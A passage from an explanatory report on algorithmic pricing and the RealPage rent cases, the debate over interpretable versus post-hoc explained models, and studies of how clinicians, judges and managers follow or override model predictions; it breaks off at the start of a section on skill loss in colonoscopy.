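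Margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price, rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with just two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted, by 28 percent according to a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. The pump price rose by a much smaller percentage, because the margin is only a small part of it.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had helped stations only by cutting costs or predicting demand, stations with no competitors and stations whose competitors had not adopted it should have gained too. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

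Fast responses alone could lead to high prices, with no agreement between the owners. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes 500 litres of sales from the other, it earns €135 a day until the other matches the cut. Then both earn €90. The cut is worthwhile if the competitor takes several days to notice, but not if its software responds within minutes. When both stations have the software, neither has a reason to cut first. In computer simulations, Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that learning programs could also reach high prices on their own, by learning to punish a competitor that cut its price.

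A station owner who judged the software by profit would be right to call it a success, even if drivers were paying more than before. As with the tax audits, explanations of individual prices would not have revealed that drivers were paying more. The researchers could show it because they had prices from every station, including those without the software.

### Rents and RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations on what rent to charge, according to Fortune (2025). The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants. The department alleged that the software used confidential rent information from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. Competitors would normally keep such information secret, whereas stations in Germany could see each other's prices on public displays.

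Evidence on whether pricing software harms renters is mixed but worrying. Calder-Wang and Kim (2023) found that landlords using the software responded more to the market, lowering rents in a downturn to fill flats and raising them more in a boom. This could benefit some renters, since fewer flats stand empty. But Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated that weaker competition added about $25 a month to the average rent of the affected flats. This estimate depends on their model of how landlords compete, so it is less certain than a direct comparison of prices.

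RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025 without paying damages. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that there was no trial, no finding on the facts and no admission by the company. A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* on 19 May 2026. RealPage's chief executive said in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* that the company's software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

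Some landlords have also settled. In March 2026, the court approved the federal settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental homes. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. LivCor, another landlord, agreed to pay nine states the same amount, and the judge approved that deal in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In a separate case brought by renters, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed in 2025 to pay a total of more than $141 million. These cases ended in settlements, so no court has decided whether the software raised rents unlawfully.

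Under its settlement, RealPage must stop using landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. ProPublica reports that the company must also stop surveying landlords to collect such data. RealPage may still train its models on confidential data that is at least 12 months old, and it must redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. The settlement restricts the data that competitors can share through the model, but does not require the model to be simple enough for a landlord or renter to follow. Restricting the data is a more direct remedy for the harm the government alleged. It will not prevent the effect that Assad and colleagues found in Germany, where the stations' prices were already public.

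## Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers found most of the faults described in the preceding sections by comparing a model's results with what happened to people, and an explanation of the model would often have added little. The best-known exception is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk, a fault that people found by reading a model. Advocates of interpretable models want this to be the normal way to find faults. Many developers have instead kept their opaque models and added post-hoc explanations, which use a second method to account for a model's output afterwards.

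### How the asthma rule came to light

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a US project in the mid-1990s that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Nobody found this rule in the neural network itself, but it had learned from the same kind of records, so the project's members assumed that it had picked up the same pattern.

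The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

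Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the patient's chance of dying, and g converts it to a scale on which effects add, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ shows the extra effect of a pair of inputs. The curve for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 for those 85 and over. On the log-odds scale, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The model has 56 such terms, and a doctor can view each as a graph.

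The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, did better because they got more care and got it earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk by Caruana, adds heart disease to the list. Nobody noticed the other patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. The project's researchers were probably right to fear that their network had other faults.

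Because the model is a sum, an expert can repair it by flattening the graph for asthma, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. It helps to do this after fitting the model, because if the developers deleted asthma from the records before fitting, the model could assign some of the same low risk to wheezing, which many asthmatic patients have.

Asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, so the records can't show how high the redrawn line should be, and an expert has to judge. The repaired model will also look slightly less accurate than the faulty one on those old records, so an ordinary out-of-sample test would favour the faulty model. This is a problem for anyone who relies on testing alone. London replies that the faulty model is right about patients under existing care, and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that it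 would be correct for a health insurer.

The people who read the rule recognised it as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. An equally misleading pattern involving something doctors know little about might have looked like a discovery.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She says a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it misdescribes the model in one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

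An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Suppose a model predicts who will be arrested from age and past offences, both of which are correlated with race in the US data Rudin has worked with. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce many of the same predictions from race. It would then attribute a man's high risk score to his being black, although the first model never uses race. Heat maps show which part of an image affected the output, but not how. Rudin prints two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute, and they look essentially the same.

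Rudin's main example of a needless black box is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares COMPAS with a computer-generated list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. COMPAS and the three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

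The program that wrote the rules searched for the list that minimised

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the list gains a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This penalty on length keeps the list short enough to read. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea to penalize changeable models.

Rudin's example is strong, but her argument that explanations must be wrong does not show that they are useless. A nurse who learns that a patient's score is high mainly because of falling blood pressure can check the blood pressure, even if the explanation gets the size of the effect wrong. A perfectly accurate description can also be useless, such as a list of every number in a neural network.

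Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations. They argue that the near-consensus for requiring such explanations in health care overstates the benefits and understates the drawbacks. A second algorithm produces the explanation, which need not be the reason for the prediction, so a doctor may feel that she understands a model when she doesn't. Unlike Rudin, they conclude that regulators should concentrate on checking whether the product is safe and effective, including through clinical trials.

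*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (2026), published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, replies to such critics. It accepts that the explanations are approximations, but argues that they can still give users a working understanding of the model, help doctors justify their decisions, and make doctors who use the model more accurate. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy, while the other two depend partly on what counts as understanding or justification.

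### A test with 457 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They asked each clinician to read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

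The clinicians judged two of the cases without a model and were right 73.0 percent of the time. Six others came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave any patient aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, so they should have helped clinicians notice the problem if heat maps protect against bad models.

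| Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left them less accurate than with no model. Clinicians who saw heat maps also gained slightly more from the accurate model, but the intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

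When clinicians saw predictions alone, the biased model did about four times as much harm as the accurate one did good. On these figures, a hospital would need accurate predictions in about 80 percent of cases for the benefit to offset the harm (11.3 ÷ 14.2). With heat maps, it would need them in about 67 percent (9.1 ÷ 13.5). Both estimates are very uncertain. The clinicians were also answering a survey rather than treating patients, and the researchers had made the biased models much worse than any a hospital would knowingly install.

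Jabbour thinks clinicians have trouble because they must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. When a heat map shows a bright patch over the ribs, a doctor has to work out that the model may be estimating age, and then decide, without help from the heat map, how much to discount the model's prediction.

### Later studies of medical images

The wider literature looks more favourable, but few studies have tested safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading models. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an increase. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong, and two of those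 reported a benefit. In another of the six, clinicians followed the model in 86 percent of the cases that the researchers had chosen because it was wrong.

The count of 23 also includes improvements that came from the models' predictions rather than the explanations. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 percent with predictions and heat maps. The predictions produced most of the improvement, and the further 0.8 points could be chance. About two thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60 percent of them as having a high risk of bias. Only one study tested explanations in real time, with 45 doctors in an emergency department, and the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

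*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, including only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen of these studies measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This is probably a fairer summary than 23 out of 34, because larger studies are less likely to report a positive result by chance. Some explanations may still help. Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of a particular patient's result did better than general descriptions of the model.

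### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

Researchers often measure clinicians' trust in a model because it is easy to ask about, and because they hope that clinicians who trust a good model will use it. But an explanation can raise trust in a model's wrong answers as much as in its right ones. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and in each case one of them is right. This table uses made-up numbers to show how many of the doctor's final decisions are correct with three kinds of explanation.

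| Explanation | Follows the model when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Correct decisions if the model is right in 70 | Correct decisions if it is right in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive | 60% | 60% | 54 | 46 |
| Informative | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |

The persuasive explanation improves decisions only if the model is right more often than the doctor when they disagree, and any other way of persuading the doctor could have the same effect. The informative explanation improves decisions whether or not the model is right more often, although the doctor follows the model less often than with the persuasive one. A study that measured only trust or agreement would wrongly rank the persuasive explanation above the informative one.

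Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference directly in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric trainee to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed images the model had learned from and heat maps of the matching parts. They counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician relied on the model for an image where its estimate was better than hers, or did not rely on it where its estimate was worse.

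The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with explanations, a further change that could easily be chance. Appropriate reliance went from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, which could also be chance. The clinicians felt slightly more confident with explanations, but did not trust the model more. To measure how far the model moved them, the researchers used

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

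If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and she settles on 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's prediction, a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 without explanations and rose to 0.71 with them, again not a significant change.

The ten clinicians varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Some became more accurate and some less. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly the ones who had improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including years of experience, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, they could have detected only a very strong predictor. A hospital that tested explanations on a few enthusiastic staff could still easily misjudge their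 effect on everyone else.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports an experiment by Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. People without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous, and primary care clinicians listed possible diagnoses for various skin conditions. They saw a model's prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

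Every version made the untrained users more accurate, mainly because they followed a model that was usually right. They trusted the plain-language explanations whether these were right or wrong, found vague ones more convincing, and became more confident in their wrong answers. Clinicians mostly caught the model's mistakes and did best with the prediction alone. The two groups had different tasks, which may account for some of the contrast. Xu attributes it to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the model against it, while untrained people use the explanation to form an opinion.

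The people least able to notice a bad explanation were also the most inclined to believe it. This is a concern for the many patients who now consult language models, because the explanations these models generate often don't reflect what produced the answer.

### Stock allocation at a fashion company

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate model that clinicians understand could do patients more good than an opaque one, which clinicians may ignore. The argument assumes that people are more willing to follow a model they can read, but in a retail field experiment people were more willing to follow one they could not read.

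In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decide how many products to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, employees got a recommendation from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

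Employees accepted more of the recommendations from the model they could not interpret. When they overruled the interpretable one, their stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue, even where the two models performed about equally well. The losses therefore seem to have come from the overruling rather than from a worse model.

Suppose the readable model gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the last three weeks, in which a store sold 4, 6 and 10 bags, most recent week first. It recommends 5.8, or about six. An employee who can see the sum may decide that rain kept shoppers away last week and send nine. She will sometimes be right, but people can nearly always find a reason like this to change a recommendation, and at Tapestry such changes made the results worse on average. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", a name they arrived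 at after 31 interviews with 14 employees.

The interviews also suggested another reason, which was that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model and took this as a sign that it worked. The experiment can't separate the effect of the colleagues' involvement from the effect of the opacity, so it does not show that hiding a model's workings is enough to make people follow it. It also covered only one company, whose employees could not tell from the sum whether the weather would repeat itself. But it refutes the general claim that people follow a model more readily because they understand it.

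In one series of laboratory experiments, people who could see how a model worked were no more likely than others to follow it when they should have. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

If readable models were always less accurate, users would have to give up accuracy for a benefit that these experiments seldom found. Rudin calls that trade-off a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or blood pressure. Caruana and colleagues' results, given here as AUROCs, support her.

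| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves for single inputs | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosting | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Caruana and colleagues accept that older readable methods, such as logistic regression and single decision trees, are often significantly less accurate than opaque ones, but on these two tasks the models built from curves matched the opaque models' accuracy. A wider test, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five models built from such curves with six common machine-learning methods on twelve data sets. The modern versions of the readable models achieved competitive results.

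In the earlier sections, simple models mostly predicted about as well as complex ones. A random forest barely beat logistic regression on US mortgages, and ridge regression did best on Dutch inflation. Share returns were an exception, with neural networks earning about twice the Sharpe ratio of a simple regression before trading costs. Epic's second sepsis model also beat its more readable predecessor, but Epic had changed the training target as well as the method.

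However, readability is a matter of degree. The readmission model used thousands of inputs, and no doctor will look through thousands of graphs. Rudin herself notes that people can handle only about seven items at once.

She argues that reading a model can help make the next version more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. Comparing finished models on a fixed data set does not measure this benefit.

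Images are different because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains with images, but thinks developers can build some readability into them, for example by having the network compare parts of an image with examples it has learned. Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound model works this way. On its own, it had an average error of 9.4 days, much lower than the clinicians' error, although this doesn't show what an unrestricted network would have achieved. For advice in free text, nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

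An organisation can use a readable model for the cases where it does as well as an opaque one, and the opaque model for the rest. Researchers who tried this could explain 74 percent of cases on average while keeping the accuracy of the combined system.

Accuracy is also not always what a business needs most. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning* (2022) describes a week-long experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which randomly assigned 10.4 million customer visits to one of two methods of choosing products to display. Alibaba's machine-learning algorithm estimated how likely the customer was to buy each product, and showed the ones with the highest expected revenue. The simpler alternative took account of products competing with each other:

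chance of buying product i = wᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here w is a product's attractiveness, the sum covers every product on display, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Suppose there is room for two of three products: a $100 coat (w = 0.5), a $40 shirt (w = 3) and an $80 bag (w = 0.5). Shown alone, they would bring in about $33, $30 and $27 per visit, so ranking them individually selects the coat and the shirt. That pair would bring in $38, less than the $45 from the coat and the bag, because the shirt draws buyers away from the coat.

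The simpler method predicted purchases less accurately in the experiment but earned significantly more per visit. It did best for sellers whose customers usually buy one item, where competition between products matters most. Knowing part of the mechanism, that a customer who buys one product often won't buy another, increased earnings more than a better forecast did.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it is inexpensive to follow and shows buyers how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing an interpretable model for their task. Companies that sell secret models have a reason to oppose it, because customers might stop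 paying if they learned that a model made of three rules performs as well.

### Explanations for developers

The failure of heat maps to help the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment is weak evidence that they are useless to developers. The clinicians saw one patient at a time and could not change the model. A developer can compare hundreds of heat maps across groups of patients and retrain the model if something is wrong. A bright patch over the ribs on one heat map may look like a quirk, but the same patch in most patients over 80 would suggest that the model is estimating age.

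When Zech and colleagues found that their pneumonia network was responding to the word "portable" on X-rays, even Rudin commented that the problem would have been noticed if the model had been interpretable, or merely explained. That is probably too optimistic about post-hoc explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal misleading correlations, and other research in which many heat-map methods gave results that did not depend on the model. A developer can check for this dependence by scrambling the network's weights. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

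Developers can also treat an explanation as a guess to test, which a doctor with a patient waiting can rarely do. If a heat map suggests a network relies on a text marker, they can cover the marker on a thousand images and see how many predictions change. If it suggests the network relies on age, they can compare its errors in older and younger patients. An approximate explanation may be good enough for this purpose, because it only has to point to the right test.

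## How people follow, override and come to depend on the models

A doctor, lender or manager who disagrees with an opaque model's prediction can't check how it was produced, so she has to use her other knowledge to judge whether it is wrong in this case. Always following the model would waste that knowledge, while always overriding it would make the model useless. Most people follow it in some cases and override it in others, and their decisions can be worse than the model's would have been alone.

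### How a person can make a good model worse

Suppose a loan officer and a model each predict which of 100 borrowers will repay. The model gets 85 of them right and the officer gets 75.

| | Borrowers |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 67 |
| Only the model is right | 18 |
| Only the officer is right | 8 |
| Both are wrong | 7 |

Suppose a loan officer and a model are both right about 67 borrowers and disagree about another 26, of whom the model is right about 18 and the officer about 8. If the officer follows the model in half of the disputed cases but can't tell which ones it got right, she makes 67 + 9 + 4 = 80 correct decisions, more than the 75 she would make alone but fewer than the model's 85. If she could always tell which was right, she would make 93.

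If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding a model is better than following it only when the person is right in more than half of the cases they override. A nurse who dismissed every alarm from Epic's second sepsis model at Michigan would be right about seven times in eight, but the cases she missed would matter far more than the unnecessary checks she avoided.

Many published studies cannot show whether people using AI do worse than the AI would alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results. Sixty-seven of the studies of diagnosis compared people with and without AI, but only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. In the other 31, a rise from 75 to 80 correct decisions would look like a success even if the model alone would have made 85.

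### Radiologists with an accurate model

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) measured a neural network's performance on its own. In the study, 227 professional radiologists also read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the network's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the network never used. The radiologists estimated the chance that each patient had certain abnormalities, and the researchers compared these estimates with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

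The network had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have raised this to 0.88. Seeing the network's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and its own by 18 percent, but on average the radiologists became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the network lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

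The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the network was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists combine the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

The radiologists judged the odds of an abnormality before and after seeing a neural network's prediction. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to her own reading and a weight of 1 to whatever the prediction adds to it. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the network's prediction a weight of only 0.26. They also behaved as if the prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

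Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), and then sees a prediction that would, by itself, multiply the odds by 4. With these weights, she ends up at about 30 percent. If the network has detected something she missed, the right answer is 50 percent and she has adjusted too little. If it has only picked up the same faint shadow she had already counted, the right answer is still 20 percent and she has adjusted too much.

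Giving the network too little weight would only have lost some of the benefit. The harm came from treating its prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, because a prediction can mean the opposite of what it seems to. A prediction of 40 percent may be high for a typical patient but reassuring for one whose X-ray looks so suspicious that the network would normally have predicted 60 percent. In 22.5 percent of readings, the prediction pointed one way by itself and the other way when combined with the radiologist's estimate. Seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate in those cases.

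Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each X-ray either to the network or to a radiologist working without it, with the radiologist taking the cases where the network is unsure. The MASAI breast screening trial used part of this approach, with software deciding which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

The experiment is limited because the radiologists knew that their answers would not affect any patient, and because it measured accuracy by agreement with five specialists, who could share the same mistakes. Nearly half of the radiologists did improve with the network, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. That makes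 sense, because radiologists need to know both their own error rate and the model's to decide when to override it.

### When the model is wrong

Radiologists can underuse a model on average and still make serious mistakes by following it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

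| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without it. But unless the 12 mammograms were much harder than the rest, the wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, though they were weak evidence that it was reliable, since a system that is right only 80 percent of the time would get ten in a row about one time in nine.

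These radiologists got a single grade, while those in the chest X-ray experiment got a probability, which showed them when the network's prediction was uncertain. This may be one reason the first group seems to have trusted its system too much and the second too little.

Wrong suggestions may also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. A radiologist who has hardly looked at part of an image has little evidence of her own for overriding the model.

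Experience seems to protect people from following wrong advice in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some that the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the wrongly marked scans as normal without the AI and 23 percent with it. The very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal either way. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings. Jackson and colleagues found two larger studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Still, a hospital should not assume that its senior staff will catch a model's errors, because the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

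### Machine-made radiotherapy plans

Doctors may also treat a model differently when a real patient's treatment depends on it. In 2021 Chris McIntosh and colleagues in Toronto tested a random forest that produces radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. A plan sets the directions and strengths of the beams so that the tumour gets a high dose and nearby organs get as little as possible. The researchers compared the model's plans with human-made ones for 50 past patients, then for 50 patients awaiting treatment.

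*Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that reviewers judged 89 percent of the machine's treatment plans acceptable, and that median planning time fell from 118 to 47 hours. Doctors chose the machine's plan over the human one for 83 percent of past patients, but for 61 percent of the patients they were about to treat. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

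The doctors compared the plans without knowing which was which, according to the study's abstract on cancer.fr, so simple distrust of machines can't explain the fall unless they could recognise the machine's work. *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, the title of a statement from the team's hospital group, UHN, suggests that the issue was trust. The doctors may instead have thought harder about details that the model did not consider, or preferred familiar-looking plans when more was at stake.

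Personal taste may also have played a part. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, cancer specialists found 90 to 95 percent of machine-made plans acceptable, but two of the four almost never preferred them to human-made plans, while the other two often did. The overall rate at which doctors choose machine-made plans could therefore depend considerably on which doctors review them. Whatever the cause in Toronto, a hospital that had tested the model only on past patients would have overestimated its use by about a third.

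### Hiring managers, judges and child protection staff

Lower use of a model is a loss only if the people who reject its advice make worse decisions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined this in a 2018 paper on 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer.

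Some managers often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers had output data for some of the employees and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive ones, which could have justified the shorter stays.

The managers could interview applicants, which gave them information the test lacked, but on average this evidently did not help them choose whom to make an exception for. Comparing managers is weaker evidence than an experiment, because managers who made many exceptions may also have run worse workplaces, which people leave sooner. The researchers therefore also compared yellow applicants whom managers hired first with green applicants from the same pool whom they passed over and hired later. The green applicants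 still stayed longer.

In the United States, some courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated whether judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, which means stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants.

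One study found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

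Overrides have also protected people from a faulty model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score for each case. For a time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case, even without knowing how the model worked.

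In these examples, useful overrides relied on information that the model lacked, such as what a caller had reported. The Dutch central bank's forecasters had a similar advantage over machine-learning models because they knew about announced tax changes. An organisation can check whether its staff have such an advantage by recording each override and its outcome. The record will be incomplete if an override prevents anyone from learning the outcome, as when a lender refuses a loan that the model would have approved.

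### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Staff can override a model well only while they can still judge a case themselves. Some doctors now use software that marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) on the screen during a colonoscopy. If they come to rely on the marks, they may find fewer polyps when they work without the software.

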